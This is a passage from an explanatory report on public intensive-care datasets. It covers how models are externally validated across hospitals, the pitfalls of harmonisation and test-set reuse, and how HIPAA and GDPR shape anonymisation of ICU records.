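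NWICU is the only other dataset in the table with more than one hospital. All its patients were treated between 2020 and 2022, so it reflects care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Londschien and colleagues found its measurements sparser than those of most other datasets, especially for urine output, one of the two signs of acute kidney injury. Its version number, 0.1.0, suggests it is still a preliminary release.

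### The European datasets

The Swiss and Austrian datasets have far more frequent measurements than the American ones. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes 681 variables from a 60-bed unit in Bern, with most bedside readings stored every two minutes. The Austrian dataset, SICdb, has readings once a minute. A ten-minute fall in blood pressure is clear in either dataset but can be missing from a record with one value per hour.

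HiRID gives every ICU stay a new patient number, so researchers can't study who returns to the ICU, one of the three outcomes Bohlen and colleagues predicted in Boston and Dresden. They also can't prevent a patient with two stays from ending up in both the training and test groups, which would make internal validation results look slightly too good.

SICdb covers four ICUs at the university hospital in Salzburg. Rodemund, Kokoefer and colleagues (2024), in *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb), a freely accessible intensive care database*, explain that for technical reasons the database includes only 41 of the hospital's 58 intensive and intermediate care beds. The missing beds held many of the internal-medicine patients, so surgical patients are overrepresented and mortality is low, and a model trained on SICdb learns mainly from people recovering from operations.

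SICdb has one advantage for testing how model performance changes over time, because it keeps the year of admission. HiRID hides the year to protect privacy, and MIMIC-IV gives only three-year bands. A researcher can compare MIMIC-IV patients from 2017 to 2019 with those from 2020 to 2022, but can't pick out patients from the first wave of COVID-19.

AmsterdamUMCdb is the only one of the European datasets not on PhysioNet. It has a new version, Van Gogh 2026.01, according to DANS's *How to reuse data* (2026), a presentation from an event at the Dutch national archive for research data. The new version uses OMOP, an open standard for arranging health records so that the same code can run on data from different hospitals.

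### The Asian datasets

PIC comes from a children's hospital with 119 critical-care beds in five units, including one for newborns. Its test and drug names are in both Chinese and English. It omits the clinical notes because Li and colleagues had no automatic tool for removing personal details from Chinese text. Instead, they used software to extract symptoms from the notes. Two of them checked a sample of 100 notes and found about 92% of the extracted symptoms correct. Vital signs are available every five minutes during surgery, but otherwise only when a nurse charted them.

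The Zigong database is much smaller and covers only patients with a suspected infection, so it suits studies of sepsis better than studies of ICU patients in general. The Zhejiang adult database includes everyone admitted to two ICUs at Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Establishment of a Chinese critical care database from electronic healthcare records*).

In the Zhejiang data, 438 hospital admissions ended in death and another 1,202 ended with the patient leaving "not cured". In a model of in-hospital death, those 1,202 would be labelled as survivors, although some of them may have died soon afterwards. This could make death rates and model errors hard to compare with those from a hospital where fewer very sick patients go home.

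SafeICU comes from a children's ICU at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. It is small but detailed, with vital signs recorded every 15 seconds over almost ten years, and the hospital is still adding to it. *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (Devadiga, Singh and colleagues) used 984 stays by 621 children who had enough continuous monitoring.

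One study tested whether a model that learns from frequent readings still works where staff write them down only occasionally, as in many poorer hospitals. With the data thinned to one value every 10 to 60 minutes, the AUROC for predicting shock stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. However, the study defined shock as a high ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, and both were among the model's inputs. Predicting a doctor's diagnosis of shock would probably be harder.

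### The same outcome in two datasets

Londschien and colleagues applied one definition of circulatory failure to nine datasets. Failure began within the next eight hours for 17.8% of the hourly samples in eICU and 3.9% in SICdb. Given the counts behind these percentages, the American patients in eICU were probably not over four times as likely to deteriorate.

| | eICU | SICdb |
| --- | --- | --- |
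| ICU stays | 188,257 | 27,115 |
| Patients with usable samples | 29,671 | 19,802 |
| Usable hourly samples | 288,092 | 1,125,649 |
| Samples followed by circulatory failure | 17.8% | 3.9% |
| Such samples per 100 ICU stays | 27 | 162 |

The last row follows from the others but reverses the order of the two datasets. The definition requires both a blood pressure and a lactate result. Only about one in six eICU stays had usable samples, compared with more than nine in ten patients in SICdb. The American hospitals probably tested lactate mostly in patients doctors were already worried about, so the 17.8% describes an unusually sick minority. In Salzburg, nearly every patient was tested, including many stable ones, which lowered the percentage.

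Missing laboratory connections can't explain most of this gap. Londschien and colleagues could use creatinine results from 97,458 eICU patients but lactate results from only 36,132, and both tests would normally arrive through the same connection.

SICdb's higher count per stay doesn't prove that its patients were sicker. A hospital that tests lactate more often will catch more episodes of circulatory failure and have more hours that researchers can score. Treatment to raise blood pressure also counts towards the definition, so local practice affects the count. The two percentages mix differences in patients, testing and treatment, and nobody can separate these effects using the figures alone.

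Other outcomes vary less. Severe kidney injury followed within 48 hours in 10.2% of eICU samples, 4.1% of SICdb samples, and between 3.6% and 8.1% of samples in the other seven datasets. Creatinine is tested more routinely than lactate, so selective testing probably distorts these figures less.

PIC and Zigong have so few blood-pressure readings that the standard definition of circulatory failure would have left almost no patients without the condition. Londschien and colleagues relaxed the definition for those two, so the resulting rates of 1.2% and 4.6% are not strictly comparable with the rest. The children in PIC also have typical creatinine levels about half those in MIMIC-IV, so a model trained on adults could mistake a dangerously high value in a small child for a normal one.

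### New releases and new restrictions

The largest new dataset of 2026 is MIMIC-BR, which Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*. It covers 30,599 adult ICU patients at Einstein Hospital Israelita. PhysioNet published it in May and released version 1.0.1 in August.

The first version of the Brazilian dataset has serious limits for prediction research. Its table of deaths in hospital has 46 rows, or about one for every 665 patients. That is implausibly low for intensive-care patients, so many deaths are probably missing. The dataset has 1.3 million laboratory results and vital signs, or about 44 per patient. HiRID's monitors produce that many values for a single vital sign in an hour and a half. To protect privacy, the Brazilian team also grouped unusual lengths of stay and changed the discharge dates to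 match. Researchers testing models of death or long stays on Latin American patients should therefore check with the hospital before relying on this version.

A few smaller releases also contain new patients. *YHD-HOSP dataset* (2026) has records from Yuhuangding Hospital in China that a team had used to study blood bicarbonate and death. The Kingston ICU AF dataset, which PhysioNet published in July 2026, is for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

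Many other new entries repackage existing records. One is a copy of MIMIC-IV in a format that a group of more than ten American academic medical centres developed for ICU data. Another, ELDER-ICU-DB, appeared on PhysioNet in October 2026 and combines older patients from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU, SICdb and a Zhejiang database. Such collections save researchers work, but if a model were trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on ELDER-ICU-DB, some of the test patients would also be in its training data, so the test would not be a true external validation.

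Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela from certain datasets, to comply with a US rule on sending sensitive personal data abroad. Chinese hospitals supplied three of the datasets in the table, and Chinese teams ran several of the kidney-model tests that Bakhit and colleagues reviewed. The rule may therefore reduce the number of external validations.

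In March 2025, PhysioNet posted a notice that the NIH was reviewing the repository for possible changes under directives from the US administration. MIMIC-IV was still available on PhysioNet's front page in November 2026. Staff changes have caused long delays for new applicants since June 2026.

### Which patients are missing

The nine datasets that Londschien and colleagues combined contain about 444,000 ICU stays. American hospitals supplied 78% of those stays, and Beth Israel Deaconess alone supplied 29%. Researchers who use several public datasets may therefore still be studying mostly American patients, and often the same patients as other researchers.

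The twelve datasets in the table come from seven countries: the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Austria, China, India and Brazil. None comes from Africa, the Middle East or Australia. South Korea has a project called K-MIMIC, which Steil and colleagues mention as a counterpart to their own. It also has VitalDB, a public dataset of very detailed recordings from Seoul National University Hospital, but the patients were in operating rooms, not an ICU.

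India and Brazil each have one hospital in the table, and the Indian one treats only children. Both hospitals are major referral centres with better equipment than most in their countries. A model that works on their records could still fail at a district hospital where nurses take vital signs by hand a few times a day.

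## How is a model tested on public datasets, and what can such a test not show?

Before researchers can test a model on a second public dataset, they have to harmonise the two datasets, which means converting both to the same variables, units, time steps and outcome definition. For example, a team that trained the kidney-injury model on MIMIC-IV would have to harmonise that dataset with AmsterdamUMCdb before testing the model on the Amsterdam patients. A mistake in harmonisation can look like a fault in the model, or hide one.

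### From two datasets to one test

The team begins by finding creatinine and urine output in each dataset, where they have different names and codes. A free program called ricu (Bennett and colleagues, 2023) automates much of this search. Its dictionary lists where each dataset stores clinical concepts such as heart rate or creatinine. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, extended the dictionary to eight ICU datasets and one from an emergency department. The vasopressor norepinephrine corresponds to one entry in MIMIC-IV, five in HiRID and 41 in eICU. Antibiotics correspond to 1,173 entries across the nine datasets. Researchers usually read a missing drug entry as "not given", so a team that found only 30 of the 41 eICU entries could wrongly record some patients in severe shock as having received no norepinephrine.

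The team then has to convert the units. American laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL and most European ones in µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Without the conversion, a healthy Amsterdam value of 80 µmol/L would enter the table as 80 mg/dL, which is impossibly high. The usual filter for implausible values would delete it, along with nearly every other creatinine result from Amsterdam, and the model would run without its most important input. The team also has to convert recorded urine volumes to millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour, because KDIGO counts urine output as low when it stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for at least six hours.

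The team then puts everything on an hourly grid and decides how to handle the empty cells. Burger and colleagues carry the last observed value forward for as long as necessary, fill any cells that are still empty with the average, and enter zero for missing treatments. The team also has to check timestamps, because a blood sample taken at 06:00 may not produce a result until 07:30. If the table lists the result under 06:00, the model gets it 90 minutes earlier in the test than it would in a hospital.

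Both datasets need the same outcome definition. For example, a patient's creatinine might be 0.9 mg/dL on arrival at 06:00 on Monday, 1.1 on Tuesday morning and 1.3 at 05:00 on Wednesday. The Wednesday result is the first that is at least 0.3 higher than a value from the previous 48 hours, so her kidney injury begins then. With a 48-hour horizon, every hour from her arrival to that point gets the label "yes". Under the rules that Burger and colleagues use, an hour gets the label "no" only if the data show at least once within the horizon that the patient is stable. Hours without such evidence get no label, and the team leaves them out of training and testing. A hospital that rarely measures creatinine therefore has fewer hours to score, as happened with lactate in eICU.

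Within MIMIC-IV, the team splits the data by patient so that one person's stays can't end up in both the training and test groups. Duplicate records can cause the same overlap. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* describes a dataset of 1,014 records with 562 repeated sensor readings. A random split would put copies of many training cases into the test group, and a model could score well by memorizing them.

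Everything the model learns from data must come from the training data, including the averages that fill gaps, the scaling of each variable, the model's settings and the alert threshold. These details can change a test's results. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) designed a rule for when a hospital may act on a prediction without human review. When they calculated the gap-filling values from training patients only, instead of from all patients, the share of one neural network's predictions that passed the rule rose from 52.1% to 60.1%.

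Finally, the team runs the unchanged model on the Amsterdam patients and reports its AUROC and calibration, with a range of uncertainty. Teams usually get this range by drawing many new samples of patients from the test data, with repeats, and recalculating the score for each. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* used 1,000 such samples and reports a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.68 for the Boston sepsis model's AUROC of 0.67 in Berlin. This range accounts only for chance in which patients were in the Berlin data, so the result at another hospital could be far outside it.

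The Berlin calibration results also need careful reading. The paper describes the Boston model as reasonably calibrated in Berlin, but the team had first readjusted its predictions using Berlin patients, so a hospital that skipped this step could get worse results. The team's calibration measure, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 depending on which predictions they scored. With one prediction per patient, a model that gave everyone the average risk of 10.3% would also score 0.09.

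Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB), which Rockenschaub helped to develop, automates most of the later steps. It takes data that ricu has extracted from five datasets, selects patients, builds labels for standard tasks such as kidney injury, fills in missing values, trains models and scores them. Two teams that use it with the same settings can compare their models directly. Hospitals can instead convert their own records to a shared format such as CLIF.

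Researchers still have to use judgement when choosing the settings. YAIB excludes stays shorter than six hours or with a gap of more than 12 hours between measurements, whereas Burger and colleagues accept stays of four hours and gaps of up to 48 hours. Harmonisation also leaves differences between hospitals. When Burger and colleagues plotted their converted data so that similar moments of care appeared close together, the points still clustered by hospital.

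### Reading the result

Burger and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model that predicts kidney failure within 48 hours. The model, a set of decision trees trained on MIMIC-IV, had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out MIMIC-IV patients. The table compares its results on other datasets with those of models trained on each dataset's own patients.

| Test dataset | Model trained on MIMIC-IV | Model trained on the test dataset |
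| --- | --- | --- |
| eICU (US) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SICdb (Salzburg) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| PIC (children, China) | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The Boston model's score fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on eICU and rose to 0.95 in Amsterdam. It scored 0.02 below the local model on eICU and 0.01 below the local model in Amsterdam. Most of the gap between 0.84 and 0.95 therefore comes from how easy each dataset's patients are to rank, and a paper that reported only the Boston model's scores would mislead readers about both places. The largest shortfall against a local model is among the children, as expected of a model trained on adults.

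Kidney models transfer well between HiRID, AmsterdamUMCdb and SICdb. Burger and colleagues extracted these three datasets at five-minute steps and the others hourly, and they suggest that the time step matters, but their figures don't really support this. On HiRID, models trained on the hourly eICU and MIMIC-IV data scored 0.92 and 0.93, while models trained on AmsterdamUMCdb and SICdb both scored 0.92. The pattern is similar when models are tested on AmsterdamUMCdb. These datasets seem easy for any model trained on adults.

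### Two datasets from one hospital

A test can meet all the technical requirements and still not be external, for example when a model is trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on MIMIC-III, which come from the same hospital and share some patients. The MIMIC-IV kidney model had an AUROC of 0.91 on MIMIC-III, slightly higher than on its own held-out patients. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in models that predict death in hospital. The models' average AUROC was 0.846 when they were trained on one version of MIMIC and tested on the other, and 0.836 when they were trained and tested on the same version. Anyone who mistook these tests for external validation would conclude that the models perform just as well at a new hospital.

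Yu and colleagues recognised the problem and added a test on eICU. Models trained on either MIMIC-IV or eICU and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.816, only 0.02 below the average within each dataset. Across the three types of model, those trained on MIMIC-IV's Boston patients dropped from 0.856 to 0.798 on eICU, while those trained on eICU rose from 0.816 to 0.834 on the Boston patients, who were easier to rank. In each dataset, the imported models scored about 0.02 below the models trained there, so transfer worked about equally well in both directions.

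To avoid overlap between the two MIMIC versions, careful studies, such as the one by Londschien's team, keep only the stays that MIMIC-III labels as CareVue, the ICU software that the hospital replaced in 2008. Researchers can't remove the overlap by deleting the later years, because MIMIC shifts its dates to protect privacy. Using only the CareVue stays gives a reasonable test of whether a model keeps working over time, but the test still involves only one hospital.

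### When the second dataset lacks something

The Chicago dataset NWICU has little data on urine output, one of KDIGO's two criteria for kidney injury, so a team can't properly apply that criterion there. Suppose 100 patients develop kidney injury and 40 of them show it only through low urine output. Without urine data, those 40 count as unaffected, and if the model flags 30 of them, those 30 correct alerts are counted as false alarms. The best remedy is to define the injury by creatinine alone in every dataset, including the one used for training. The model then predicts a narrower condition than the one doctors diagnose, but the definition is the same in every dataset.

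Burger and colleagues list the rate of kidney failure in the Zigong data as 0% after rounding, and they report no kidney results for that dataset. Every patient in it had a suspected infection, so the 0% is much more likely to reflect missing measurements than healthy kidneys.

The Berlin team had no culture results, so it used three days of antibiotics as a sign of infection, whereas the Boston labels required antibiotics together with a culture test. In the team's description of the Boston patients, all 3,730 with sepsis had received antibiotics, but only 2,760 had received them for three days or more, so about a quarter would probably not have counted as sepsis in Berlin. Some of the 0.17 fall in AUROC may come from this difference in labelling rather than from the move between hospitals. Relabelling the Boston patients by the Berlin rule and scoring the model again would indicate how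 much.

If a dataset lacks some of a model's inputs, the team may also end up testing a different model. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, developed using 25,370 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV. A language model graded the course of each patient's illness from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summary. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these grades to score each treatment decision, and another algorithm learned a treatment policy that earns high scores.

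AmsterdamUMCdb lacked four of the variables: two measures of blood clotting, a carbon dioxide measurement and a score for chronic illness. So Tan and colleagues trained a second reward model on the variables that both datasets share and applied it to 4,404 Amsterdam patients. They then trained new treatment policies on the Amsterdam data. They report that their findings held up under external validation, although the effects were smaller. This is a fair claim about the method, but they never tested the full reward model or the policies learned in Boston on the Amsterdam data, so the study gives no evidence that those policies would work at another hospital.

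A team can also keep an input and fill in the missing values, which may be worse. Yu and colleagues kept temperature in their models although they had no value for 91.7% of the eICU patients, and they gave those patients a typical value from the training data. They had taken vital signs from eICU's two tables of monitor readings, but many of the missing temperatures may be in a separate table of nurses' charting. If so, the models lacked information because of how the researchers searched the dataset, and the test would make them look less transferable than they are. Readers often can't check for such problems. Of the 84 externally validated studies in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 22 did not state how they handled missing data.

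### Which predictions to score

The Berlin team tried hourly scoring, a single prediction per patient, and taking each patient's highest score, which is the method used in the main tests of Epic's sepsis model. Taking the highest score makes patients who stay long without developing sepsis look riskier than they are, because a patient with 120 hourly scores has more chances of one high score by luck than a patient with 24.

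The team corrected for this by shortening the records of patients without sepsis, as it also did for hourly scoring. The correction raised the AUROC by 0.04 in Boston and 0.08 in Berlin with the highest-score method, but it lowered the Boston AUROC by 0.14 with a single prediction six hours before the end of the record. The bias can therefore go in either direction, and a reader can't adjust for it without knowing exactly what the researchers did.

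The choice of method can even change which model performs better. The neural network beat logistic regression in every main comparison except the one in Berlin that used a single prediction six hours ahead and did not correct for length of stay.

The team also tested the model's predictions of sepsis up to 100 hours ahead to check what it had learned. Signs of sepsis should hardly be present four days before it begins. In Berlin the AUROC fell towards 0.5 at long horizons, but in Boston it stayed higher. The team suspects that the model had learned signs of generally poor health or habits specific to the Boston hospital. Other teams could easily copy this check, since it needs no retraining.

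### The same two datasets, again and again

Of the 84 validated studies, 70 used MIMIC, eICU or both, and 36 used no other data. US data appear in 77 studies, European data in 15 and Chinese data in 15. Seven studies used AmsterdamUMCdb and three used HiRID. Rockenschaub and colleagues wanted to check whether accuracy falls more on other datasets, but the 14 studies that used neither MIMIC nor eICU were too few to tell. The average AUROC loss of 0.037 therefore mostly describes models trained or tested on at least one of these two datasets.

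Moving a model between MIMIC and eICU might be a fairly easy test. Burger and colleagues found that models transferred particularly well between the two, which they attribute to similar clinical practice within one country. Rockenschaub and colleagues advise choosing test data that match the intended use, so that a model for German hospitals is tested at several German hospitals. Worse performance later in a poorer country would not contradict the German result.

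*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* in which researchers trained a model to identify high-risk pregnancies. They used easily available public datasets in place of data from the intended patients, then tested the model on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria.

| | Public data | Nigerian hospitals |
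| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 4.5 points | 23.4 points |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |

The ranking was still fairly good, so "fail" is too strong a word for it, but the predicted risks were unusable without recalibration. The choice of public data also mattered. A model trained on one collection had an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, and a model trained on another had 0.816. Yesil stresses that the AUROC was only 0.581 among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. With so few records, the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.43 to 0.73, so the model could be anything from worse than chance to moderately good for these women. The public data were also poor. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records and kept 1,524, and one of their sources was probably the Bangladeshi dataset with the 562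 repeated readings.

### Reusing a test set

Researchers often test on the same patients. In Rockenschaub's counts, eICU served as external test data in 35 of the 84 studies, and MIMIC in 29. A team may test several models, adjust them after seeing the results and test again. Other teams read which designs did well on eICU and start from those. In both cases the test data gradually influence the models, although nobody has trained on them directly.

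Part of the resulting bias is luck, and its size depends on the number of patients. Yu and colleagues tested on 5,000 eICU patients, of whom about 460 died. In a sample of that size, chance moves an AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.013 in either direction. If 20 equally good models had independent errors that large, the best of them would score about 0.82. In all 200,000 eICU stays, the error is only about 0.002 and the best of 20 would gain almost nothing. (Models tested on the same patients tend to err in the same direction, so the real gain would be smaller still.)

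Adding more patients does not reduce the other part. Researchers publish and copy designs that happen to suit eICU's hospitals and software, and drop designs that would have done better elsewhere. The only reliable protection is to test on a dataset that few people have used.

Burger and colleagues sensibly chose their models' settings using only the datasets they trained on. For some results, however, they trained a model on each dataset in turn and reported the one that transferred best to the test dataset. They could identify that model only by testing them all. They present these results as a reference point and acknowledge that a hospital couldn't realistically choose its training data this way.

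A related worry is that a language model trained on the test records may repeat a memorized outcome instead of predicting it. The full MIMIC and eICU tables should not be on the open web, since every user signs an agreement, but many papers and programs based on them are. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the language model graded discharge summaries that already described how the patient had fared, so memorization would have helped it little. It would matter more for a model predicting death from first-day records. The safest test for such a model uses patients admitted after its training ended, at a hospital that has never released its records.

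### Old records, and treatment nobody gave

The Amsterdam test by Tan and colleagues used records that were generally older than their Boston records. The Amsterdam patients were admitted between 2003 and 2016, and the Boston patients between 2008 and 2019. Tan and colleagues selected patients in both places using the Sepsis-3 definition, which dates from 2016, so most of the Amsterdam patients were treated by doctors using an earlier definition of sepsis. Good results on these older records suggest that a method is robust, but they are weak evidence of how well it will work for future patients.

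Old records can also contain information that was added after the time of the prediction. Yu and colleagues predict death and long stays from a patient's first 24 hours, and their inputs include the patient's other illnesses. In MIMIC, the hospital assigns diagnosis codes for billing after discharge. If the researchers took these illnesses from the codes, the models may have used information that no doctor had on the first day.

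A more basic limit is that records show only what happened under the treatment patients received. If a policy recommends less fluid than the doctors gave, nobody knows how the patient would have done with less. Tan and colleagues therefore compared patients whose treatment was close to the policy's advice with those whose treatment was not. Larger differences from the advice were associated with more deaths and fewer days free of organ support.

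This result could reflect confounding rather than a benefit of the policy, because doctors give the heaviest treatment to patients who are getting worse. A policy that recommends moderate doses will differ most from the treatment given to these patients, who are the most likely to die regardless of treatment. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but this doesn't account for what happened afterwards. They describe their results as associations, not as effects of treatment.

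Prediction models are easier to test on old records because the records show whether a kidney-injury forecast came true. But such a test can't show whether staff would respond to an alert or whether their response would help the patient. Rockenschaub and colleagues see retrospective validation as a way to find weak models before anyone spends money on a trial.

### What shared data make possible

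Private datasets have most of the same defects, and fewer people can find them. The review also suggests that shared data made external validation much more common. One of the 53 studies published before 2018 had been externally validated, compared with 83 of the 519 published from 2018, the year eICU came out. More than half of all the validated studies used eICU. Greater awareness of the problem must have helped too, but research groups without a partner hospital had few ways to validate a model externally except on shared data.

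Shared data also let people settle disagreements. A researcher who doubts the kidney results of Burger and colleagues can obtain the same records, change the definition of kidney failure and see whether the results hold. The Berlin study can be checked only partly in this way. The team published its code, so anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could relabel the Boston patients by the Berlin rule. But checking the Berlin results requires the Berlin records, which must stay inside the Charité under data-protection rules and hospital policy.

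## Why do most hospital records stay private?

Most hospitals treat their records much as the Charité does. An ICU record can identify a patient even without the patient's name, and a hospital can't recall a file that researchers have downloaded. American and European law both let hospitals publish records that no longer identify anyone, but meeting that standard takes months of work and removes details that researchers need to test a model well. Some hospitals also withhold records for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

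### How a record without a name can identify someone

Suppose a hospital publishes a table of 50,000 ICU patients admitted over ten years. The table gives each patient's admission date, sex and age. With 3,650 dates, two sexes and 70 possible ages, there are 511,000 combinations, about ten for every patient. If the patients were spread evenly, about 91% would share their combination with no one else. A neighbour who remembers that a 63-year-old man went into intensive care on 4 March 2015 would probably find a single matching row, and could then read the rest of his record.

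| Details in the table | Combinations | Patients in each, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission date, sex and age | 511,000 | 0.1 |
| Admission year, sex and age | 1,400 | 36 |
| Sex and age only | 140 | 357 |

Removing the date helps a lot, but the average group sizes overstate how well it protects some patients. Most ICU patients are old, so a 20-year-old may still be the only patient with her combination of details. Medical details also narrow the search. If the neighbour knows that the man had an operation that one ICU patient in 100 has, the group of 357 shrinks to three or four, and the group of 36 probably shrinks to him alone.

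Privacy researchers call a dataset k-anonymous if every patient shares their combination of identifying details, such as age and sex, with at least k − 1 others. Someone who knows only those details has at best a one in k chance of picking the right row. This doesn't always protect the patient. If all five 82-year-old women in a group have the same infection, a reader who knows his aunt is one of them learns her diagnosis without finding her row. Careful teams also check that the sensitive details vary within each group.

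### What public datasets hide, and what that costs

To prepare MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues removed the identifiers that US law lists and replaced patient numbers with random ones. For each patient, they also picked a random number of days and moved all the dates forward by it, so that every admission seems to fall between 2100 and 2200. Two blood tests taken from one patient four hours apart are still four hours apart in the dataset, but two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have arrived years apart.

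Each record still narrows the real year to a range of three. In an example from the MIMIC documentation, a patient's shifted year of 2153 corresponds to 2008, 2009 or 2010. If the patient returned in 2154, the real year of that visit was 2009, 2010 or 2011. Everyone over 89 gets the age 91, and the team deleted dates of death more than a year after a patient's last discharge. Researchers therefore can't use these data to model how risk differs between patients aged 90 and 99, or to test a forecast of two-year survival.

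The loss of calendar order matters more, because it limits temporal validation. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones at two Chicago health systems where they had real admission times, but they had to split the MIMIC patients at random. MIMIC's three-year bands allow a rougher test, such as the one Hourani's team ran on Boston patients from 2020 to 2022. The bands are too wide to train a model on everything up to a given month and test it on the next, which would show when the model began to fail.

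Shifting each patient's dates separately also hides which patients were in the ICU at the same time. Researchers can't tell how full the unit was when a patient deteriorated, which matters because staff in a crowded unit may measure and treat patients differently.

The European teams treated dates differently. Faltys and colleagues shifted HiRID's dates but preserved the season, day of the week and time of day. They also converted old units of measurement to the latest ones, because the old units could have revealed roughly when a patient was in the hospital. Rodemund and colleagues kept only the year of admission in SICdb and expressed other times as seconds since the patient arrived.

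Both teams grouped age, height and weight in steps of five, which can change a kidney-injury label. Suppose a woman who weighs 72 kg passes 35.5 mL of urine an hour for six hours. That is 0.49 mL per kilogram an hour, just low enough to meet KDIGO's criterion. If the dataset gives her weight as 70 kg, the figure becomes 0.51 and she counts as unaffected. Few patients are this close to the threshold, so the grouping probably matters less than the missing calendar order.

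### Two routes under American law

US hospitals follow a privacy rule made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its section *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, available in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives hospitals two ways to turn patient records into data that the rule no longer protects.

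Under one route, known as Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, from names and telephone numbers to device serial numbers and full-face photographs. It may keep the year of an admission, birth or death but not the day or month, and it must put everyone aged 90 or older in one group. The only location detail smaller than a state that it may keep is the first three digits of a postcode, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

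The other route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The rule doesn't define "very small". This route can allow more detail than the checklist, or require a hospital to remove more.

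Safe Harbor is easier to follow and to check. But its list omits diagnoses, operations and body weight, all of which a neighbour or colleague might know. The requirement about actual knowledge covers only risks the hospital has noticed. MIMIC-IV is stricter than the checklist in one respect, because it hides the exact year of admission.

The rule also allows a limited data set, which may keep full dates, towns and postcodes. These records remain protected health information. A hospital may share them only for research, public health or its own operations, and only with a recipient who signs a data use agreement. A limited data set therefore suits a project between two hospitals that want to test a model in calendar order, but not a public release. If the hospital learns that the recipient keeps breaking the agreement and it can't stop the violations, it must end the sharing and report the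 problem to the government.

### Europe's test, and how Amsterdam passed it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it has no checklist for making records anonymous. Data are anonymous if nobody could identify the patient by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Pseudonymised data, which have codes in place of names while somebody keeps the key, are still personal data. A hospital needs a legal basis to share them, and it also needs one to anonymise records.

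Even data owners can confuse anonymisation with pseudonymisation. Rodemund and colleagues write that SICdb is anonymised as defined in Article 4(5) of the GDPR, but that article defines pseudonymisation. The dataset may well be anonymous anyway, since it contains few dates and no place names.

*A guide to sharing open healthcare data* (de Kok, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team in Amsterdam prepared the first European ICU dataset, AmsterdamUMCdb, for sharing. The team relied on the GDPR's exemption for scientific research because asking so many patients for consent was not feasible. It left out patients who had opted out, deleted direct identifiers, images and nearly all free text, and replaced dates with the time since admission. It then estimated how easily someone could still identify a patient, removed more data, and repeated both steps until outside reviewers,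 including patient organisations and experts on privacy and ethics, were satisfied.

The team imagined three intruders, whom Elbers (2026), in *AmsterdamUMCdb*, describes: a friendly researcher who recognises an acquaintance by accident, a rogue researcher who searches deliberately with public information, and a rogue insurance company that uses its own customer records. For each of them, the team multiplied three probabilities:

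P(re-identification) = P(access) × P(intention) × P(re-identification if the data were public)

The team assumed that the friendly researcher has 150 acquaintances. The dataset covers 20,109 patients and the Netherlands has 13.7 million adults, so the chance that at least one acquaintance is in the data is 1 − (1 − 20,109/13,700,000)^150, or about 20%. Most researchers would therefore find nobody they know, and one who did would still have to pick out the right row. The team assumed that the insurance company has a 27% chance of getting the data through a breach.

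The rogue researcher posed the greatest risk because he could target whichever patient was easiest to identify. The team estimated his chance of success at 5%, at the strict end of the commonly accepted limit of 5% to 10%. With only the Safe Harbor checklist, his chance would have been 14%, and he could potentially have identified 12,153 patients, or 60% of the dataset. The team removed little data to get the extra protection. It deleted 265 admissions and blanked the weight, height or diagnosis of 415 patients.

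This is the most concrete evidence on how well the American checklist protects ICU patients, and it's not reassuring. But the team calculated the percentages without attempting an attack, and the results depend on what they assumed an intruder would know. The percentages also describe Dutch patients, so they don't measure the risk for MIMIC or eICU. The estimate can go out of date, because the GDPR's test depends on the available technology, and better software for searching and linking public information would raise the rogue researcher's chances.

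European regulators are revising their advice on anonymisation. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. A commentary by the law firm Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), traces this "relative" approach to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final text could still differ from the draft.

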